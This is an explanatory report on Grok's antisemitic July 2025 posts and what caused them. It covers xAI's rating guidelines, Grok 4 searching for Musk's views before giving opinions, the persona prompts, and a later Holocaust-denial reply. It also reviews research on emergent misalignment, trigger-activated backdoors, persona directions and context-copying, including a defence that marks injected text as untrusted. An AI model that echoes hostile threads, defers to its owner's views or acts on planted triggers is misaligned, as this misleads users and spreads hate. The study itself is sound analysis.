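A company's instructions to the people who rate its model's answers are a fairly direct guide to what it rewards in post-training. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*, from February 2025, draws on internal xAI documents and conversations with seven current and former employees.

xAI calls its annotators "tutors". New tutors had to read a document with ten priorities for rating Grok's answers, among them "be unbiased", "do not follow popular narratives uncritically" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge". They also had to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture".

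The sample answers show the political slant more clearly. xAI wanted "a hard yes" to the question of whether white people can experience racism, and it marked an answer about the effects of racism on marginalised groups as a violation of its principles. It also objected to a reply saying that a Disney "diversity quota" had some benefit. Other examples were milder, such as a question about whether misgendering people or a nuclear war would do more harm. Grok was supposed to say that misgendering can be hurtful but that the scale of harm is very different.

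Grok was supposed to avoid what xAI called "social phobias", including racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, unless a user raised them. A tutor following this rule would mark Grok down for lecturing people about antisemitism when nobody had asked, which is very different from training it to be antisemitic. A model trained this way could conceivably also be slower to object to antisemitism in a thread, but nobody has published a test of that.

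xAI's "political neutrality" project, launched in late 2024, seems more relevant to what happened later. Tutors challenged Grok on subjects such as feminism and socialism and then adjusted its answers. They were meant to make it more open to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories, and less cautious about topics that might offend people. In May 2025, Grok's answers cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. In July, according to xAI, Grok's prompt included an old line telling it not to be afraid of offending the politically correct. If the project worked as intended, xAI had already rewarded Grok in training for answering that way.

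Business Insider's report is evidence of training that took place. The tutors' document was still in use in early 2025, around the time Grok 3 came out. The ratings probably influenced Grok 3, but the report does not establish which version of Grok they shaped or how much they mattered relative to the rest of its training.

Four of the workers felt that the methods heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one worker described the job as training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". But another, who had done similar work elsewhere, thought it was "really just very normal work". Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, said he would be surprised if other companies explicitly told annotators to let a chatbot entertain conspiracy theories, but that little is known about how those companies handle such subjects.

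Without xAI's editorial instructions, Grok gave moderate answers in the New York Times test. This suggests that the tutors had not given it extreme politics by default, though they may still have made it more willing to join in when other people were being offensive.

xAI's interest in the manners of X did not end in July. When it laid off annotators that September, it also gave workers tests that would decide their future roles, Business Insider reported. One, called "Shitposters and Doomscrollers", asked them to rank posts from X. Another covered Grok's "Personality and Model Behavior". These tests came too late to have influenced Grok 3, and they show whom xAI wanted to employ more than what it taught the model.

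### Musk's plans for the training data

Musk has blamed Grok's training data for its politics since shortly after launch. In a December 2023 post quoted by Musk Watch, he wrote that the internet "is overrun with woke nonsense" and promised that Grok would get better. VentureBeat reported that on 21 June 2025, after a conservative X user complained that Grok leaned left, Musk proposed using the next version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and correcting mistakes, and then training a model again on the result.

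In the same week, Musk asked X users to suggest "divisive facts", meaning things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". The suggestions included Holocaust denial and other conspiracy theories, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025).

Both posts describe plans, and xAI could hardly have carried out the larger one in the 16 days before the code update of 7 July. The model that was supposed to do the rewriting had not yet been released, and training a new foundation model on trillions of rewritten words would have taken much longer. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI research group Humane Intelligence and used to work at Twitter, told Axios that changing the training data would be "fairly expensive", though Chowdhury did not rule out that xAI would try. On 12 July Musk was still complaining about "garbage" in the foundation model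 and promised that the next one, V7, would be better. He would have had little reason to say so if xAI had already retrained Grok on a corrected corpus.

The "divisive facts" are harder to rule out as training data. A company can fine-tune an existing model on a few thousand short statements in days or less, and Musk announced an improved Grok on 4 July without saying what had changed. Read mentioned speculation that xAI had trained Grok on the replies and added that retraining is expensive, but a small round of fine-tuning costs much less than training a new foundation model. Snoswell, who studies AI accountability at Queensland University of Technology, wrote in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that it was not known whether xAI had used the replies or how it had checked their quality.

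Training on such material could have affected Grok's behavior far beyond the topics it covered, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Such training might explain the Hollywood answers that weekend, but neither it nor an early switch to Grok 4 would explain why Grok got so much worse on the night of the 7th.

Musk's posts after the apology come closest to an insider's statement that Grok's training data were at fault. In the posts, which Maginative reproduces alongside the company's explanation, he complains about garbage "at the foundation model level". This seems to contradict xAI's claim that the model was not the root cause.

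By "garbage", Musk probably meant mainly text that he considers left-wing, which makes the two statements less contradictory. He had also used the word in June, when he complained that Grok was too liberal. On 13 July he wrote that the internet contains "a vast mountain of left-wing bullshit", a much smaller mountain of the right-wing kind, and not much in the middle. He was therefore probably not conceding that neo-Nazi forums had corrupted Grok.

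Musk conceded that several hours of work on the prompt had failed to keep Grok between "woke" and "MechaHitler". If he is right that the training data contains two opposed bodies of text with little between them, a small change in instructions could shift the model from one to the other. That would explain how a few careless instructions could have triggered the July posts. But Musk gave no evidence for this description of the data, and other developers train on much the same internet text.

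### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Soon after Grok 4's launch, users noticed that it looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports testing this by asking the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanding a one-word answer. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, then replied "Israel".

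On Willison's first attempt, Grok searched for Musk's views even though the question did not mention Musk. The Decoder reported similar searches when Grok was asked about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but Grok did not search for Musk's views when asked for the best type of mango.

Grok's visible reasoning included the statement "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered", according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*. Grok's search queries are better evidence than this stated reason because they record what the system did.

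Grok did not always search for Musk's views. Another user asked the same question, and Grok looked for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ignored the one-word limit, ran five searches and produced a table of arguments for each side. Asking for Grok's own opinion seems to have triggered the search for Musk's.

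Willison then asked Grok for its system prompt and its search tool's instructions, and found no mention of Musk in either. The prompt included an instruction to use sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial subjects, which should have steered Grok away from relying on Musk's posts. Nobody had found a hidden instruction, though there could have been one, and Read thought that finding it would shock nobody.

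Willison's best guess was that Grok often looked up Musk's views when asked for an opinion because its prompt identified it as Grok 4, built by xAI, and it had the information that Musk owned xAI. He thought there was a good chance that this behavior was unintended.

xAI's explanation of 15 July was very similar. When a user asked "What do you think?", xAI wrote, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. But because it knew that it was Grok 4 by xAI, it searched for what the company or Musk might have said, in order "to align itself with the company". The prompt therefore supplied one ingredient, the sentence giving Grok its name and maker. Chatbots commonly have a sentence like that in their prompts and do not go looking for their chief executive's views. The step from that sentence to Musk's posts came from the model.

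xAI had also changed how it trained Grok to use search. Unlike Grok 3, Grok 4 learned to use certain tools during training, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A model rewarded for looking up facts may start looking up its own opinions too. That is only a plausible guess, because xAI has not explained where the habit came from.

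The same statement covered another failure, in which Grok 4 searched for a surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Neither the deprecated instructions nor a hostile thread was involved. The newer model had drawn on the reply bot's posts from the previous week.

xAI dealt with both problems by editing the prompt. Besides the line telling Grok to rely on its own "independent analysis" and not on Musk's views, Willison (2025) found a separate edit for questions about Grok itself, telling the model that outside sources "cannot be trusted" and that it should rely on its own knowledge and values. It was also to avoid searching in these cases, to which xAI later added the words "even when asked".

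Read suspected that the searches and the Hitler posts both happened because Grok was trying to be like Musk, whom Read considers antisemitic. Musk's own jokes about having shaped Grok's personality make this somewhat more plausible. But if xAI's account is right, the searches and the posts came from different models, and Grok 3 did not consistently imitate Musk. In May it had publicly corrected him about the white crosses in South Africa, and even on 8 July it was blaming Trump's cuts for deaths.

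### How a prompt can suppress a trained tendency

A car with badly aligned wheels drifts to the left unless the driver holds the steering wheel slightly to the right. A passenger who sees the car going straight cannot conclude that the wheels are fine, because the car will drift again as soon as the driver lets go.

A line in a system prompt can work in the same way. Adding a line about independent analysis changes Grok's context, which makes it less likely to search for Musk's posts, but leaves the numbers it learned in training unchanged. If xAI deleted the line, or something else in the context outweighed it, the habit would return. xAI evidently understood this, since it had promised two days earlier that a fix to the underlying model was coming.

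In a comparable case, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports how often a cheaper, quicker model contradicted its own beliefs under pressure. With the ordinary prompt, the model did so on 47% of questions when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not. Adding three sentences that told it to be truthful cut those rates to 21% and 54%. The added sentences reduced the model's dishonesty, but their absence does not explain how the model learned it. They also helped much more when the model reasoned first, so a developer cannot count on a prompt to restrain every model equally well.

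The July repair is harder to interpret than a simple deletion because xAI also added instructions. It removed the deprecated lines and gave the reply bot a new prompt, which told it not to engage directly with people who seemed to be manipulating it. If deleting a line and changing nothing else stops a behaviour, the line was contributing to it, but an added line may stop a behaviour whatever its cause. Better behaviour after 12 July would therefore not show whether xAI had removed the cause or restrained a tendency that was still there. The unpublished ablations could show which it did.

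### The missing system card

Most leading developers publish a system card when they release a major model. Eight days after xAI launched Grok 4, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company had launched it without one and had not disclosed safety tests for earlier versions either. When xAI said on 12 July that the underlying model was not the root cause, outsiders therefore had no published safety test of Grok 3 to check that claim against.

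At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI joined other developers in promising to be transparent about their models' abilities and risk assessments. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report on Grok 4 "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major labs. Marks wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly, and cited Grok's searches for Musk's views as an example of undocumented behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI were also among the critics of xAI's safety culture, which some called "completely irresponsible", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* (2025).

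These critics work for xAI's competitors, and OpenAI and Google had also released models before publishing reports on them. But anyone could confirm that Grok 4 had no card. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, disputed the claim that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results. Such tests usually measure abilities such as helping to make weapons, so good results would not have shown how easily Grok could be led into antisemitism.

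### What the later model cards add

The Grok 4 model card is dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the launch. In it, xAI named only broad types of training data and standard methods, and did not mention the tutors' political guidelines or rewritten sources. xAI did admit that "previous generations of Grok", which would include Grok 3, had been willing to facilitate serious crimes and had shown "susceptibility to hijacking via injected instructions".

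Hijacking, in this sense, is when text from a web page or another source diverts a model from its task. xAI described a slightly different problem in July, when it said Grok had adopted the tone of the thread and set aside its values. In both cases, a stranger's text overrides the developer's intentions. The admission makes it more plausible that Grok 3 was unusually easy to influence. It came less than six weeks after xAI had said that the root cause was independent of the model.

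xAI also wrote that it checks whether Grok 4's training "may cause it to display biases". Its test uses mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Another AI model compares the two answers for differences in sentiment and gives each pair a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, where 1 means significant bias. Grok 4 averaged 0.36. xAI said that its system prompt had sharply reduced political bias but did not give the score without the prompt, which is the figure that would have said most about the training.

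Grok 4 Fast did much worse a month later, averaging 0.79 with reasoning and 0.89 without. Since a pair can only score 0, 0.5 or 1, an average of 0.79 means that at least 58% of pairs showed significant bias. The scores do not show whether the bias was to the left or the right. xAI did not explain the increase, and its next two cards, for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, have no political bias score.

In July 2026, xAI published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) under its new trading name, SpaceXAI. The card reintroduced a bias test, this one called "epistemic bias", on which the model's rate was 20.4%.

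| Model and date of card | Political bias | Sycophancy | Main safeguards against such tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 0.36 | 0.07 | System prompt |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | 0.79 (0.89 without reasoning) | 0.10 (0.13) | System prompt on top of safety training |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | No score | 0.19 (0.23) | Training for honesty and against sycophancy |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | No score | 0.04 | Penalties during training |
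| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 20.4% on a new test | 0.01% on an internal test | Training, system prompts and filters |

Over this period, xAI came to rely less on prompts and more on training to control its models' behaviour. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a method in which a second model judges how bad any undesirable behaviour is during training, and the software reduces the reward accordingly. This is a reasonable response to finding that prompts were not enough.

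Grok 4.20 was less likely than Grok 4 to accept a user's wrong answer to a factual question. xAI also ran a test closer to what happened in July. It took real conversations, on UFO sightings for example, and made two versions of each in which the user held opposite beliefs. Grok 4.20 was almost as easily swayed as Grok 4 in this test, giving substantially different responses to the two versions in 35% of the pairs, compared with 36% for Grok 4.

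xAI measured how often its models cooperated with misuse when the system prompt encouraged it. The rate was 16% for Grok 4, 20% for Grok 4.1 and 32% for Grok 4.20. xAI attributed the latest increase to Grok 4.20 being better at following system prompts. A bad system prompt can therefore lead one xAI model to cooperate with misuse twice as often as another because the models were trained differently.

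These xAI figures are the closest published data to a comparison of two models under the same bad instructions. They cover misuse rather than hate speech, and they do not include Grok 3. Even so, they make it hard to treat a bad prompt as a complete explanation, because they show that the model largely determines what such a prompt can do.

xAI does not report a separate result for antisemitism or other hate speech in any of these cards. The refusal test it introduced with Grok 4 covers twelve kinds of serious wrongdoing, such as terrorism, hacking and child sexual exploitation, but not hateful speech. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that the refusal results in its earlier cards came only from English prompts, though it had described the test as covering six languages. Those six did not include Polish or Turkish, two languages in which Grok's insults caused diplomatic trouble.

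xAI has become quicker at publishing. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and its card is dated six days later. The card gives January 2026 as the end of its pretraining data, which almost certainly include many reports about MechaHitler. In July 2025 xAI had told Grok 4 to trust its own knowledge of who it was over what it found on the web. That instruction protects a newer model less well, because some of what it knows about Grok comes from those reports.

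## Laboratory experiments on what shifts a model's character

xAI was rewarding Grok for avoiding "woke" answers well before July 2025. When Grok praised Hitler that month, several commentators suggested that this training had backfired and given the model a Nazi persona that nobody at xAI intended. If so, xAI could have searched its training data for antisemitism, found none, and still missed the cause. The suggestion drew on a surprising experiment with computer code from earlier that year.

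### The theory that "anti-woke" training backfired

Ryan Cooper, an editor at the magazine The American Prospect, made the fullest argument. Developers train chatbots to be kind, helpful and truthful, and to avoid bigotry. Cooper thinks this training makes them "woke", and that training a model to be the opposite activates everything antisocial it has learned from English text, including cruelty, dishonesty and Nazism. Andreas Schou, an AI researcher, told Cooper that Musk keeps insisting his project differs from being a Nazi, while the model keeps telling him that "statistically, that's not the case".

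Whether this is right depends on what xAI rewarded. Unlike cruelty, a conservative answer about taxes is not the opposite of kindness, so a model could in principle learn to give conservative answers without becoming cruel. In the discussion that Mowshowitz collected, the OpenAI researcher roon thought that this was possible but hard, and that a developer would need thousands of examples of tasteful answers to touchy questions. Another X user, Arthur B, joked that xAI must have trained Grok on insecure code, but seriously guessed that the company had tried to extract an ideology from clusters of X users whom Musk follows.

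Mowshowitz thought that accidental misalignment had played some part, possibly a large one. He also suggested an alternative explanation, that xAI had trained Grok very hard to adopt the perspective of whatever context surrounded it. That would also be a fault in training, but Grok would then be imitating the threads it read, and its replies would be only as bad as those threads.

### Models trained on insecure code

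Arthur B's joke referred to *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues gave chatbots a small amount of extra training. The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. It included no instructions to express harmful opinions or praise anybody.

After training on insecure code, GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, gave troubling answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, according to Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*. Its answers included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. Fortune (2025) reported that the effect appeared in several models but was strongest in GPT-4o and a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The 20% figure is not an estimate for everyday use, because the questions left a lot of room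 for troubling answers. One, for example, was about what the model would do as ruler of the world.

Betley and colleagues used control datasets to find out what the model was learning. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class didn't either, so the flaws alone were not enough. The effect seems to arise because someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably malicious, and the model became more like that sort of person. The researchers published a later version in Nature in 2026.

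They also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave bad answers to other questions mainly when the phrase was present. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, a follow-up on smaller models, found that such triggers need less data than previously known. A developer who tested such a model without the trigger would find little wrong with it.

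In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with other kinds of bad advice, training GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

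Wang and colleagues saw visible misalignment only once wrong answers reached 25% of the training data for health advice and 75% for code. So if xAI trained Grok on some of the "divisive facts" that Musk collected in June, the effect would depend heavily on the rest of the training data. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and a version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. If xAI relied heavily on the prompt to restrain Grok, careless rewards could have done more damage to Grok than to a model with more safety training.

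### What an altered model wrote about Jews

A model can become malicious without becoming antisemitic. Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of the company AE Studio examined what an altered model wrote about particular groups in their Wall Street Journal article *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (reposted by Bownds, 2025). The article appeared on 27 June, eleven days before Grok's worst posts, so they did not design the test to explain those posts.

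Berg and Rosenblatt trained GPT-4o on a few examples of insecure code, which took twenty minutes and cost $10. They then asked it more than 10,000 neutral questions about what future it would like for various groups of people. The altered model sometimes wrote that it wanted Jews "eradicated and their history erased from the record", while the unaltered model gave only positive answers.

The model gave extremely hostile answers about Jews more often than about any other group, and nearly five times as often as about black people. It was hostile in 10% of its answers about Arabs, 7% of those about Muslims, and fewer than 5% of those about black people, Hispanics, Christians or Buddhists. Questions about white people produced the most worrying answers overall, but these ranged from hatred of white people to white supremacism. Berg and Rosenblatt did not give a rate for Jews, but it was below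 25% if the "nearly five times" and the 5% refer to the same kind of answer.

This is the best evidence for the July theory, because a model that nobody had trained on antisemitic text produced antisemitism in particular. *The Antisemitic Singularity*, in the Jewish Review of Books, offers an explanation based on the historian David Nirenberg's argument that Western thinkers have long used negative ideas about Judaism to define themselves. A system that learns patterns from their writing would learn that one too. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

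Rosenblatt did not claim that his result explained Grok. In an interview for the same article, he said the problem he had found was deep in the system, while surface issues of framing and filters could plausibly explain Grok's breakdown.

### Character traits as directions inside a model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a consistent change in these numbers that accompanies a trait such as malice. They call this change a direction, and they can add it to the activations or subtract it from them while the model runs.

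Wang and colleagues found theirs by comparing GPT-4o before and after the bad training:

1. They used a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction.
2. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after training on wrong answers, and kept 1,000.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and checked whether its answers got worse.
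4. They kept the ten with the strongest effect and read the text that activated each one most.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that tell a chatbot to play an unrestrained persona. Adding it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed most of their bad behaviour. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

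Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write as many kinds of character, including villains. Training on bad advice makes the model more likely to write as a villain, because villains give bad advice, and it then takes on villains' other behaviour too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models whose weights anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

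In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic instructed a model to display a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, in one run and to avoid it in another. They then subtracted the average activations of the second run from those of the first to get a direction for the trait. Adding this direction to the model's activations strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait. Training on flawed data also moved models along these directions.

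So instructions and training can shift a model in the same direction internally. This makes the choice between blaming the prompt and blaming the training less clear-cut than it seemed in July. In both cases, the model must already have learned the villainous character in pretraining.

Training can also remove the effect quickly. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the figure to 0.5%.

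xAI could compare Grok 3's activations before and after any training it did that summer. None of these researchers had access to Grok's weights, so their results show what could have happened to it.

### Training on politics alone

Insecure code and bad medical advice are both harmful, and nothing xAI has said suggests that it rewarded Grok for either. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) ran a closer test of Cooper's theory in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on respectable right-wing answers.

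The researchers wrote 200 questions about economics and answered them in dry academic prose. One set of answers favoured free markets and low spending, another leaned left, and a third was meant to be balanced. None of the answers contained slurs or conspiracy theories.

The model trained on the right-leaning set also moved to the right on crime, the environment and other subjects that the set didn't cover. When the researchers asked it eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", 28% of its answers were extreme, compared with none of the original model's. A set of 100 chatty answers about music, written in the voice of a conservative country music fan, raised the figure to 51%. Another model was trained on only 62 business and finance questions with right-leaning answers. When asked about *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery that purports to reveal a Jewish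 plot to rule the world, it wrote that the text had "hit a nerve".

This supports much of the July theory. xAI could have trained Grok on answers that any reviewer would have approved and still made it more prone to antisemitic output.

But left-leaning economics had a comparable effect. That model became more open to political violence, and argued that redistributing power usually takes force or a credible threat of it. Graham and colleagues also scored the models from 0 to 1 on two sets of prompts designed to draw out extreme views:

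| Model | Far-right prompts | Far-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| After right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| After left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Right-leaning training raised the score on far-left prompts as much as on far-right ones, so the training seems to have loosened the model's restraint in general as well as shifted its politics. This doesn't fit Cooper's claim that the problem comes specifically from opposing "woke" values. It fits better with roon's view that careless training of any slant goes wrong.

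The effect also shrank when Graham and colleagues mixed the slanted answers with an equal quantity of ordinary assistant data. The right-leaning model then differed significantly from the original in only two of ten categories. xAI's tutors rated answers on many subjects, which probably diluted any slant further. The New York Times got moderate answers from Grok without xAI's editorial instructions, which also suggests that any slant from the tutors was weak.

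Graham and colleagues also compared training with prompting. They put five of the training examples into the original model's system prompt. Its answers on economics moved nearly as far as the trained model's, but its answers on other subjects moved much less. Examples of insecure code in the prompt did not produce broad misalignment. These results suggest that a prompt cannot make a model as extreme as training can, but they are limited evidence against xAI's explanation because the model was GPT-4.1 and the prompt did not contain a thread full of neo-Nazi posts.

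### Bad behaviour from the context alone

Some models become broadly misaligned from text in their context, without any training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave models eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked them unrelated questions. They varied how they presented the advice but not its wording.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when the advice appeared as documents to consult. The rate was 30 percentage points higher for finance and nearly 32 points higher for sports when the advice appeared as the assistant's own past answers, in a format that invited another. When asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off the person's social support.

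Liu and colleagues then added an explicit instruction to continue the pattern, style and attitude of the earlier text. On a stricter set of questions, this raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 54.3% when the earlier text was harmful financial advice. The same instruction with sensible advice produced no misaligned answers, so the effect required both the harmful text and the instruction to continue it.

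xAI described almost exactly this combination in July. The thread supplied the harmful text, and an old line in the prompt told Grok to understand the post's tone and reflect it. Grok also had a shorter distance to go. Liu and colleagues were looking for reckless financial advice that spread to questions about loneliness, whereas Grok often only had to answer antisemitism with more antisemitism.

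The experiment included Grok 4.1, a later model than the one behind the July posts. It was susceptible, though less so than Gemini. When the reckless financial advice appeared as Grok's own earlier turns and Grok was told to continue, 35.2% of its answers were misaligned. The rate stayed below 2% when the same advice appeared as a software tool's output, even with the instruction to continue.

That difference slightly complicates xAI's explanation. Other people's posts in a thread are outside material, which Grok 4.1 mostly resisted continuing, but Grok's previous replies are its own text. If Grok 3 behaved similarly, the mechanism better explains why Grok carried on after its first offensive reply in a thread than why it gave that first reply. But xAI has not said how it laid out threads for the model, and Grok 3 may have distinguished less between its own text and other people's.

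GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such effect in the original comparison. This partly supports Mowshowitz's confidence that other chatbots would have behaved better, but he had included Gemini, which did worst.

Liu and colleagues also tested a defence, using system prompts that marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence. Without these prompts, the model gave misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time when told in either of two ways to continue the text. With them, it gave none in 105 answers for any of the four combinations of instruction and subject. If Walls was right that xAI had just deleted Grok's warnings about X posts, that deletion may have mattered more than the much-discussed permission to be politically incorrect.

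### What each mechanism predicts for Grok

Retraining and copying would leave different traces. The table assumes that the reply bot and the private app ran the same model.

| | If training had given Grok a Nazi persona | If old instructions made Grok copy its context | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | When xAI switched to the new model, including on neutral questions | When the instructions went live, mostly in hostile threads | Obscene posts within hours of the code update; a milder change days earlier |
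| Private app | Also affected | Normal, unless it received the same instructions | Normal, by all reports |
| After deleting the instructions | Bad answers continue until xAI retrains the model | Bad answers stop in fresh threads | No clean test, because the bot was off and returned with a new prompt |

The sudden onset points to copying but doesn't rule out retraining. Grok's outputs could also have worsened overnight if xAI released a retrained model with the code update, either by coincidence or as an undisclosed part of it.

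Training more plausibly explains the previous weekend's answers about Democrats and Jewish studio executives, which Grok gave before the old instructions took effect. Graham and colleagues' findings make it easier to believe that a small round of right-leaning training produced those answers, though different search results could also have produced them.

The lack of screenshots of antisemitic answers from the private app is the strongest evidence against a Nazi persona. Berg and Rosenblatt's model wrote about eradicating Jews in reply to neutral questions, with no thread to copy. If the app had been running a model like that on 8 July, even one bad answer in a hundred should have produced plenty of screenshots. The backdoor experiments leave open the possibility that training tied the behaviour to something found only in X threads, but nobody has produced any sign that it did.

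About 120 good examples can repair a misaligned model, so xAI could have retrained Grok as well as deleted some instructions in the three days the bot was off. Grok's recovery is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that those instructions caused its outputs.

Overall, copying fits the events of 8 July better than a new persona does. But these three comparisons cannot distinguish an ordinary model that copied because it was instructed to from one that training had made unusually ready to copy, as Mowshowitz suggested. In either case, behaviour would worsen when the instructions were added, stay the same in the private app, and improve when the instructions were removed. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because Liu and colleagues found that identical text changed Grok 4.1's behaviour but not GPT-5.5's.

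## How Grok behaved after the fixes

Grok's behaviour since July 2025 gives some evidence about why it copied hateful threads, which the events of that month alone could not settle. If the only cause was its old instructions, Grok should have stopped once xAI deleted them. If training had made it unusually prone to copying, it would probably go wrong again under other prompts and in other threads.

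Grok's later behavior is an imperfect test of xAI's explanations. xAI has replaced the model several times, so a later failure may come from a fault that Grok 3 never had. Such a failure wouldn't disprove xAI's account of the earlier ones, but it would be a reason to look for other causes. Every chatbot fails sometimes, and after July people were watching Grok more closely than most, so it matters how Grok compares with its rivals.

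### How the May promises fared in July

The Hitler posts came less than eight weeks after xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok around the clock.

xAI said that an update to other code brought the old lines back, and a rule about prompt edits would not necessarily cover such an update. The stricter review may therefore have worked as intended without making a difference. Publishing the prompts misled many outsiders about the cause, because the public copy lacked the lines that xAI later blamed.

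Monitoring should have helped most, because a person watching the output can catch problems no one predicted. But in July, xAI took hours to notice the Polish insults and at least three more to switch the bot off.

xAI then promised better monitoring, new checks before each release, and tests of the whole bot on simulated threads. Nothing in the later episodes suggests that the deprecated instructions ever returned. That part of the repair seems to have held.

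### Personas with conspiratorial prompts

In August 2025, Grok's website accidentally exposed the prompts for its selectable characters, which included a doctor, a therapist and a romantic anime girl. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* quotes another character's prompt, which began by telling the model to be "a crazy conspiracist" who has wild theories about everything and spends a lot of time on 4chan, an anonymous message board popular with the far right. The character was supposed to convince users that, for example, "a secret global cabal" controls the world.

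Nobody had bypassed a review to add this text. Only a month after apologising for Grok's extremism, xAI was offering a version of Grok designed to spread conspiracy theories. A character that a user chooses is different from a public account that people ask to check facts, and many novelists have written worse characters. But Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found in January that teenagers could easily reach Grok's "Conspiracy Mode", because the website did not check ages and the app accepted whatever age they gave.

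The personas support xAI's general point that a prompt can make Grok conspiratorial. They also show that xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts did not cover all of them. xAI still keeps a public repository of prompts, but people learned about the persona prompts from a leak.

### The Auschwitz reply of November 2025

On 17 November 2025, someone asked the Grok reply bot for its view under a post about a French neo-Nazi. It answered in French that the plans of the Auschwitz crematoria "do indeed show" facilities for disinfection against typhus, with ventilation unsuited to mass executions. It added, in a passage quoted by The Jewish Chronicle, that the traces of cyanide were too small to have come from repeated gassings. Holocaust deniers have long made these false claims. The Nazis murdered more than a million people at Auschwitz, most of them in gas chambers.

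The reply was still visible at 6 PM GMT on the Wednesday, with a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. Two days was a long time to leave it up, given that the Auschwitz Memorial had publicly condemned it and xAI had twice promised better monitoring. Grok later wrote that the reply had been wrong and had been deleted, and that the historical evidence for the gas chambers was clear. The Associated Press noted that X added no clarification of its own, and neither X nor xAI immediately answered the agency's questions.

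The July instructions told Grok to be blunt, human and engaging, but this reply was a dry discussion of ventilation and chemical residues, of the kind that deniers write to look like engineers. The setting did resemble July's, though. The words "do indeed" read like agreement with a claim already made in the thread, and a post about a neo-Nazi is a likely place to find one. Grok may also have found the argument through a search or learned it in pretraining. Any of these would mean that Grok could repeat Holocaust denial without the instructions xAI had blamed.

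The best point in xAI's favour is that the later problem appears smaller. In July, Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, while the November reports concentrate on a single reply. When the Associated Press asked Grok about Auschwitz that Friday, the answers appeared accurate. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agency does not describe recreating the thread, and a few questions will usually miss a fault that appears once in a thousand answers. Still, the difference in scale suggests that deleting the old instructions stopped the large volume of such replies but left a weakness that was already there.

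### Praise for Musk in the same week

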